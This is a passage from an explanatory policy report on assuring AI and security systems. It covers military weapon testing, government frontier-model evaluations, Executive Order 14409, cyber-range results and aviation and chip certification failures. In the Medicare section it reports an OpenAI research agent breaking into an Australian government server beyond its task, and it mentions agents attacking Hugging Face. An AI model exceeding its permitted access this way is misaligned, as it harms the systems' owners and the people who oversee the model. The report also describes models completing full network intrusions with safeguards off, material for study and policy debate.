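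An unreliable automated weapon can also attack its owner's side. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which can identify and engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned of friendly fire in a letter about the 90-day deadline for the new directive. He added that after a bad incident an ally might withdraw the right to use its bases or airspace. An enemy who knew this could try to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident. Testers who look for these tricks therefore help the military win, as well as protecting bystanders.

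The argument for speed is strongest when the existing equipment is known to be bad, the new equipment is simple, and a failure would leave troops about as well off as before. The mine-resistant trucks met these conditions fairly well. An autonomous weapon might not, since its failures can be worse than having no weapon. If testing takes too long, the Pentagon could hire more testers and build better test ranges instead of dropping tests. Cutting the test office saves money, but a smaller staff cannot finish the remaining tests sooner.

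### British policy and the law of war

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted JSP 936, an internal policy for military AI. It is mandatory for the ministry's staff and covers AI systems from planning to retirement. Each main part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of what they are building and refer serious ones to more senior people.

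JSP 936 is more systematic than leaving each project to make its own arrangements, and it gives an engineer with doubts a written policy to cite. However, the ministry wrote the policy, checks compliance with it and can change it. Nobody outside the ministry gains the power to stop a system under JSP 936. It resembles Directive 3000.09 in that respect, although it applies to AI in general and not only to weapons.

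The ministry has accepted a stronger check on its aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had been done carelessly and had missed the danger. The ministry then set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. The authority is part of the ministry, but it is separate from the commanders who need the aircraft, and its staff are not responsible for getting aircraft into service quickly.

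International law adds a duty that a defence minister cannot waive. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a country that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy. A waiver of Directive 3000.09's other checks leaves this review in place.

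For an AI weapon, this legal question depends on test results. A lawyer cannot decide whether a drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it confuses them where commanders intend to use it. The lawyer might approve it for use against warships at sea but not in a city. A bad enough test result should therefore make the weapon, or one use of it, unlawful.

The review has weaknesses as a safeguard, though. The treaty sets no acceptable error rate, and each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, with no international body checking the result. Lawyers also have to decide what counts as a new weapon. Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare", so there is a good case for including targeting software, but governments may disagree. If a supplier replaces the model inside that software every few months, someone will need new test results each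 time to decide whether the earlier legal opinion still applies. European armies face the same problem, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

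## What does voluntary government testing of AI models achieve?

Military and police systems often use AI models that companies also sell to civilians. An American and a British institute test the most capable of these general-purpose models, known as *frontier models*, before release. The institutes look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model.

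### The two institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a division of NIST, the standards agency that also tests face-matching software. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 NIST announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which promised to supply versions with few or no guardrails, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Testers want such versions because guardrails can hide a model's ability to help with an attack. CAISI oversees TRAINS, a task force that draws on several federal departments and tests for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

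NIST did not disclose the terms of the new agreements or the tests the task force would use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements didn't provide for public information about the tests either. CAISI has published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other language models, but it didn't need an agreement to test DeepSeek's model because it is *open-weight*, which means anyone can download and run it.

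The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the government's science and technology department, publishes more than CAISI does. Its cyber tests include 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, and simulated networks called *cyber ranges*, in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack route, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level narrow tasks but completed the whole attack in only 2 of 10 attempts. A model can therefore be good at most of the individual skills and still usually fail to combine them.

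### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 deals with frontier models.

Clause 3(a) requires the Treasury and the departments responsible for defence and homeland security to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. But the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models exceed the threshold and so become "covered frontier models". The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would fall below it. NIST has only a consulting role.

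Clause 3(b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can first ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. The order sets no deadline for an answer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects developers to have little room to dispute the answer, because the record is classified and there is no defined standard.

The developer can then give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before other trusted partners receive it. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still be taking part. The order also does not say how long the partners should have the model before the public does.

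Finally, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. A partner such as a bank or a water company might use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals have a model as capable. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, although early access to the best model could be very valuable to a business.

Under clause 3(c), none of this can be read as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer could release a model the day after it scored far above the threshold without breaching the order. The order also creates no new civil liability, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*.

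The NSA can classify a model as covered without the developer's agreement, but the classification doesn't require the developer to do anything. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that there is "no opting-out of the NSA oversight", since clause 3(a) is not part of the voluntary framework. However, Wilson Sonsini notes that the order doesn't specify how the government would obtain a model from a developer that declined to take part.

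The government does have other powers. Wilson Sonsini notes that President Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand information from AI developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. American developers therefore face more pressure than the order suggests, but they cannot tell from the order when the government will intervene.

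### The framework nobody published

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. In August the White House announced that they had met the deadline but declined to publish the framework, The Next Web reported. The benchmark and threshold are classified. The framework itself is not, but an official said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. In September a group of policy advocates asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

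Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score below the threshold. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that drug approval and vehicle safety rules involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or outside experts can eventually examine. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise based on export controls for computer chips, which use public measures such as processor speed. Officials could keep the tests classified but publish a simple screen, such as the computing power behind a model, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

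Some lawyers think that the framework could become compulsory in practice. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, observes that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the standard by which others judge a company. As a parallel, it cites California's certification of AI suppliers, which formally applies only to companies selling to the state but could set expectations across the market. Government contracts could make the framework compulsory more directly. The order requires the federal cybersecurity agency to issue binding directives to other agencies, and Wilson Sonsini notes that such directives often end up in contracts.

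Those directives are about defending government networks, not submitting models for review, so compulsory review is still only a prediction. If agencies bought only reviewed models, a company that wanted federal business would have little choice but to submit its models, but one that gave its model away or sold it only to consumers could still refuse.

### Twelve break-ins in twelve attempts

On 1 December 2026 the British institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's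 *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers deliberately planted no weak route for models to find, although The Last Ones had contained one.

The institute tried three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards switched off and without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
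| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

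GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all 12 attempts, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 78%. The evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not break in, is weaker. If it also made 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, and the institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

The older tests showed little of the gap between these models. GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. It averaged 94% on network attack tasks set by Irregular, a private evaluator, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On Zero Energy, only one of the two models ever succeeded, and it did so on every attempt.

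### What the range left out

Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff to notice an intruder and respond, so the test does not show whether the models could have avoided detection or caused damage on a live network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* offers some evidence about detection. GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but the two models had similar success rates in tasks that tested evasion, at 52% and 51% respectively. An organisation with alert defenders may therefore have less to fear from the new model than the Zero Energy results suggest.

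Because of a configuration mistake, the models also began with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though without any login details. In effect, each run started as if an attacker already had a foothold inside the company, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This may partly explain why Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. In the next version of the range, the institute plans to separately test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold.

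Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search. All the runs were on this one network, and another dozen there would provide little information about a different network. The institute nevertheless describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the range required.

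### What happened after the test

According to Constantin, the institute finished its four days of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. In a report published on 17 November, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's own scale. OpenAI explained in August that a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The institute thinks its results support the rating.

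OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it launched the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk requests and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. It isn't clear how much the institute's test contributed to these measures. OpenAI had already said in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and its *Path to Astra* describes safeguards it had prepared for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would still have an even chance of success after about eight attempts. Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI notices and blocks the account.

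The public learned of the results two weeks after the launch. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences immediately. No known response included a government decision about whether OpenAI could sell the model.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent got the Medicare server to run its commands and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

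The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Some of a developer's own agents run without the public safeguards, so for them the British test of Astra with its safeguards off is more realistic than it first appears. Critics of the Zero Energy results can still fairly say that the public does not get Astra in that form.

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, in a review of billions of past runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) recounts that OpenAI began the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI didn't tell Australia until 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the incident, when its security team emailed a public inbox for reports of security flaws. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The government was slow too, taking nine days to get the news to the prime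 minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to finish first is understandable, but the Medicare server remained vulnerable in the meantime. If someone else had found the same flaw in August, the government would have had no warning. The detailed timeline became public only because a senator asked for the documents and a minister released almost 100 pages of them.

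### How much outside evaluators can see

Testing a finished model just before release would probably not have prevented the breach, because the agent was already working inside OpenAI. The evaluation company Apollo Research makes the same point about the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. An outsider who can only send prompts to the model cannot check these procedures. A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes the results harder to interpret.

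As a remedy, Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has a stake in the proposal. Still, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's records could have looked for break-ins during training without waiting for OpenAI to announce them.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo and METR. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and OpenAI's willingness to act without being forced to, but agrees that the access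 does not match Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under a separate White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Because there was no binding rule, the company could choose which of its promises to measure itself against.

Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised developers for setting their own safety targets, also objects to relying on them to report their own risks. She called this a conflict of interest in an interview with the Intercept, listed by the AI Now Institute. The Medicare case supports her concern about delay, though OpenAI found and reported a breach that Australian officials appear not to have noticed.

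### What early warning is worth

The strongest argument for voluntary testing is that it gives defenders time. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications. It had shared the model with 50 organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Executive Order 14409 could make such arrangements more regular, and it sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate repairs.

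The time defenders have depends on how soon other people get models with similar skills. On the British AI Security Institute's narrow tasks, the best open-weight models now trail closed ones by four to five months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Once a capable open-weight model is available, criminals can run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot monitor them or block their accounts. If the same lag applied to attacks on whole networks, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's ability could be free to download by spring 2027. However, the lag is longer on the cyber ranges, and the institute warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the latest jumps in ability. Even so, 30 days of early access could be a useful share of the time defenders have.

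The institutes are also learning how to test. When the Astra models beat the Zero Energy range on its first use, the British institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute now knows that it needs harder ranges and has a more accurate idea of how quickly models are improving. It would know much less if developers had refused to cooperate until a law required it.

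But cooperation has limits. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The public cannot check the definition because it is classified. Even a thorough review would leave the developer to decide what to do about the findings. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that the industry has no standards for turning test results into changes in how companies deploy their models.

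Voluntary testing is fairly good at producing evidence, which is one of the four jobs of an assurance regime. Government testers can also judge that evidence independently of the developer. But the threshold for acceptable risk is either OpenAI's own or a secret American one, and under the order only the developer can act on the judgement.

### A proposal for independent assessors

The NSA helps set the classified threshold and decides which models exceed it. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes adding a separate assessor. Research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would test each model against the benchmark. They would send the government a classified report rating the model as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA's director would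 still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The memo estimates the cost at roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The government already uses a similar system for cloud computing, in which accredited assessors examine a service and federal officials decide whether to authorise it. The research centres have secure buildings and staff who can handle classified material. Unlike a private evaluator hired by a developer, they also don't depend on AI developers for funding.

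A second opinion could catch the NSA's mistakes, whether it had overlooked a dangerous model or held up a harmless one. The memo also argues that developers would be more willing to take part if they could trust the agencies to apply the secret tests consistently. That is plausible, but the assessors' reports would be classified too, so other developers and the public could not compare them. The centres would also rely on funding from the Department of Defense, which wants to use new models quickly.

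Private assessors could also test models, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that they would have to build an industry from scratch. It adds that government assessors might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. The institute was commenting on a proposal that would require a CAISI evaluation but let the developer release the model if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI had too few testers to meet the deadline, developers could release models without a completed evaluation. Under the FAS proposal, a developer could avoid assessment by not submitting its model.

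## What is the case for testing without binding rules?

Developers can decline assessment under a voluntary scheme. Many defenders of voluntary testing accept this flaw because they expect binding rules to do more damage. In their view, rules could require bad tests by law, fall behind the technology, make developers secretive or protect the largest companies from competition. Some also doubt that official approval means much, since regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX and accredited laboratories passed security chips whose secret keys attackers could extract.

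### Measurement before mandates

A legislator cannot set a sensible limit on something nobody knows how to measure. Chris Fall, the director of CAISI, the American testing body, said in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI". Those who want to delay legislation add that a law passed too early would lock in today's immature tests. If Congress had named The Last Ones as the official hacking test in spring 2026, the law would have been out of date by December, when the harder Zero Energy range revealed a gap between models that was barely visible on older tests.

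An obsolete test can be worse than useless if it is compulsory, because companies spend money on passing it and buyers trust the result. For example, aviation's rule on how thoroughly tests must exercise the code makes sense for ordinary software, but a neural network satisfies it with a single test.

The best reply is that a law can require a result without naming the test. After the Lockerbie bombing, Congress told regulators to certify explosives detectors before making airlines install them, and left the test methods to specialists. The testing that preceded the mandate was therefore itself required by law. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, adds that an imperfect view of the risk is better than none. That is true as long as nobody treats passing a test as proof of safety.

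The argument for waiting to set binding rules is also much stronger for some systems than for others. Nobody yet has a settled way to measure how well an AI agent defends a network, but testers can already count the knives that a scanner misses.

### Rules that arrive too late

Existing certification schemes are slow. Under the Common Criteria, the main international scheme for the security of computer products, an accredited laboratory examines a product and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, reports that an evaluation often takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The certificate covers only one version in one configuration. If the Army had to certify its network agents this way and the model inside them changed every few months, it would have to choose between uncertified agents and old ones. Patel, who used to carry out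 such evaluations, lists AI and continuously updated software among the scheme's unsolved problems.

But an update makes a voluntary test out of date just as quickly as a required one. If a proper trial takes six months and the model changes every three, the buyer has no current evidence, whether or not the law requires it. A binding rule adds a duty to wait for the evidence, which keeps the old system in use longer even when it is bad. American medical regulators have reduced this delay by approving some updates in advance, along with the tests that each new version must pass.

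Many security systems also change slowly. Schools bought weapons scanners on contracts lasting several years, and British police were searching their database with face-matching software several versions behind the current one. A law that took two years to write would still have covered both.

### What developers share willingly

Developers know more about their models than any outsider, and a government may learn less from them if it threatens them. A month before President Trump signed his order on frontier models, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed a voluntary alternative to compulsory review. Dean Ball works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Frazier works at the University of Texas law school.

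Under their plan, a developer would let CAISI test any model with significantly new abilities two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that the model would expose, for example, water companies or local election offices to attack, it would tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA's director could then decide that a significant incident was imminent. That decision would make an emergency fund available to help those organisations find and fix their weaknesses.

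Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could compel such tests. The most likely legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information about industry's readiness for war, and they think it is poorly suited to forcing the disclosure of a model. Congress could still pass a new law to authorize mandatory tests.

Supporters of voluntary testing expect developers to agree out of self-interest, because no company wants news reports that it skipped a federal test and cyberattacks followed. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also sees a political advantage, since officials with the power to block a model could withhold approval until the developer changes what the model tells users about federal policy. Developers have cooperated. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported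 in May that every major American frontier developer was taking part and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

However, some of this willingness comes from the prospect of being forced to take part. Ball and Frazier themselves recommend the scheme to developers as the one most likely to "keep a mandatory one off the table". A company that was sure no law was coming would have less reason to join. Fear of bad publicity is also a weak incentive when the government keeps the results secret.

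Binding rules need not stop people from admitting mistakes, either. Aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world, yet pilots and other aviation staff send about 100,000 reports a year to a confidential system run by NASA. American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to it since 1976, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that a pilot reports promptly.

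A voluntary scheme doesn't remove the danger of political blackmail. The Trump administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model even though no licensing law existed. A statute that listed the permitted grounds for blocking a model and let the developer appeal to a court would restrain officials more than a voluntary scheme, which leaves them free to use informal pressure.

### Buyers, insurers and courts

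David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks market pressure and product liability already discipline AI companies. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

He has a good precedent in electrical safety. In the 1890s electric wiring was causing fires in American cities, and fire insurers backed a new laboratory, later called Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical goods. The insurers paid for the fires, so they wanted to know which products burned. Manufacturers wanted the laboratory's approval because insurers and customers asked for it, and the system worked without a federal regulator.

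The European Union also relies partly on liability. From 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, Constantin reports. An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

When a security system fails, the people harmed are often not the ones who bought or insured it. A fire insurer learns of every large fire, but a school scanner that misses a knife usually leads to no claim, because the pupil takes the knife home without using it. Governments often cover their own losses instead of insuring against them. And a police force that is happy with its face-matching software will not switch suppliers even if a false match sends officers to the wrong man's house.

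Courts are a weaker check on military suppliers than on ordinary manufacturers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from most claims over design defects. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned of any dangers it knew about but the government did not. Because a company has to disclose only dangers it knows about, one that runs fewer tests has fewer to disclose.

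Victims face other obstacles:

- American soldiers cannot sue their government for injuries that arise from their service.
- The law that lets people sue the federal government excludes combat in wartime and injuries in foreign countries, so it offers almost nothing to the families in Minab.
- The government can ask a judge to keep military secrets out of a trial, which sometimes ends the case.
- A 2002 law limits what makers of approved anti-terrorism products can owe after a terrorist attack. Evolv's scanner has had this protection.

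Some victims can sue, as the Maryland teenagers have, and a man whom police wrongly arrest can sue the force. But courts usually act after the harm has happened, mainly by awarding money.

Liability should work best when a business buys software to protect itself, because the customer bears the loss and so has a strong reason to complain. But the contract may limit how much the customer can recover. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at more than $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability at less than $10 million. An airline can demand better terms in its next contract, but a school district has less bargaining power to do so.

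### Compared with the people it replaces

A strict standard can keep out a machine that is much better than the people already doing the job. In 2015, undercover testers got past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, which means the screeners stopped about 4%. A machine that stopped half of such attempts would be a large improvement, but if regulators required 99%, it would be rejected and passengers would meanwhile depend on the existing screeners.

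Khlaaf and Myers West reply that risk analysis grew up around technologies such as nuclear reactors, which do work no person could do, so engineers never judged them against human error. They think AI belongs with those technologies even when it takes over a person's job, because it doesn't fail the way a person does. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a minor risk can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale.

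An average miss rate can hide the risk of many failures at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 schools has a guard who misses 5% of knives, and the guards' mistakes are independent. The schools replace the guards with scanners that miss only 4%, but the scanners all run the same software, so they miss the same kinds of knife. If attackers take one knife of the same kind into each school on the same day, the guards will miss about 50 of them, and almost certainly fewer than 80. The scanners will miss either none or all 1,000. The scanners are better on average, but their worst day is far worse, and attackers who know the weakness can cause it deliberately.

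A company can repair 1,000 scanners with one update, while retraining 1,000 guards takes months. Guards also share weaknesses, such as tiredness at the end of a shift. So it is fair to compare a machine with the people it replaces, as long as the comparison includes failures that happen together and attackers who look for them. Testers could try to carry the same knives past scanners and guards, but somebody would still have to decide whether 50 scattered misses are better or worse than a small chance of 1,000 at once.

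Binding rules can allow for the benefits of replacing people with AI. For example, European aviation's draft guidance would relax its requirements for some systems that make flying safer overall.

### Who gains from regulation?

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the plan for legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks argues that the plan creates fixed costs that a large developer can spread over a single family of models, but that businesses using many small custom models cannot spread in the same way.

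Sacks has also criticized the threshold in a bill that he says Anthropic wrote. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill covers any model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Sacks expects it to apply to much smaller companies eventually.

Rough arithmetic supports him on this point. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 10²⁵ calculations would take about seven million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more companies.

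Whether the rules would then put those companies out of business depends on what the rules require. Wilson estimated in 2024 that a high-quality set of pre-deployment tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of what Google had spent on training its Gemini model. The figures are old, but $235,000 would still be less than 2% of the cost of a $14 million training run. Audits, extra staff and compulsory waiting periods could cost far more than the tests. For a small company that sells gun detectors and earns $2 million a year, spending $235,000 on tests would take more than a tenth of its income.

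A company's support for regulation does not by itself prove capture, since a rule can be both profitable for the company and good for the public. Better evidence would be the company lobbying for a requirement that only it could meet, opposing exemptions for small firms, or supporting rules for its rivals while resisting the same rules for itself. The clearest evidence would come later, if competitors left the market and the number of accidents did not fall.

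Some current evidence points the other way. Amodei's plan would let the government block risky training, a power that would threaten Anthropic more than a startup. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have also long worried about small models, because users can download them and remove their protections. But a company can support a principle that works against its interests and still write the details in its own favour. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

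Voluntary schemes are open to the same influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the White House's testing framework, which the public still cannot read.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators judge an aircraft's design as well as its test results, but they still approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed less than five months apart. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

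In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly force down the nose of a Lion Air jet until it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another faulty reading led to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157.

The failure stemmed from Boeing's misjudgement of a hazard. Its engineers rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because they assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The lower rating meant that MCAS did not get a more detailed analysis. Boeing did test pilots' responses to an unwanted nose-down movement in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

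The mistake got through because the approval process was not independent enough of Boeing. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful late in development, and some of the FAA officials assessing the aircraft did not know about the change. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency issued instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying.

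One rule did contribute to the problem. The FAA decides how much training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions, which gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. But without the rule, pilots would have had no guaranteed training.

Finding the fault through more test flights would have been impractical. The fleet had two crashes in roughly half a million flights. To rule out a crash rate that high with 95% confidence, Boeing would have needed about 750,000 flights without a crash. Flight tests even increased the danger, because Boeing strengthened MCAS after test pilots disliked how the aircraft handled at low speed. A simulator session that reproduced a failed sensor and all its alarms could have revealed the danger in an afternoon. But someone had to identify the need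 for that test, which is the purpose of hazard analysis, and then insist on running it.

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, banned manufacturers from pressuring them, and required fuller disclosure of safety-critical systems.

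These reforms did not fix all of Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. No one died, and the FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production. An unregulated Boeing could have made both mistakes too, and no authority could then have grounded its aircraft.

### Infineon's certified chips

The Common Criteria failed in a different way. The German company Infineon makes security chips for passports, identity cards and the small devices people use to log in securely. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that proves the owner's identity, and a matching public key that anyone may see. The system is secure only if nobody can work out the private key.

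Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *ROCA* (2017) that Infineon's software gave some keys a recognisable mathematical structure. An attacker could calculate the private key from a common type of public key for $20,000–40,000, without touching the chip. The fault had been present in certified devices since at least 2012. It affected at least a billion chips, including those in 800,000 Estonian identity cards, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018).

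In 2024 the security company NinjaLab found a flaw in another part of Infineon's software. One calculation took slightly longer for some secret numbers than for others, and a probe held near the chip for a few minutes could pick up the difference. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. An attacker needs the device itself and expensive equipment, so NinjaLab advised people to keep using their login devices.

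If the 80 evaluations had been independent, and each had had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been less than 2%. So the evaluators were either very unlikely to find this kind of flaw or repeating one another's work. Some repetition is likely, because the evaluations covered only 19 chip models. Other products also rely on a few components. *Chain of trust* (2024) found that more than 10% of all certified products depend on about a dozen chips.

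Lack of independence may also have contributed. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, as Patel notes, although nobody has shown that this caused either failure. The manufacturer also proposes what the evaluation will cover, so a product can be certified without anyone examining its most-used features. In July 2024, while Infineon was working on a repair, one family of its chips received a new certificate that excluded the cryptographic software.

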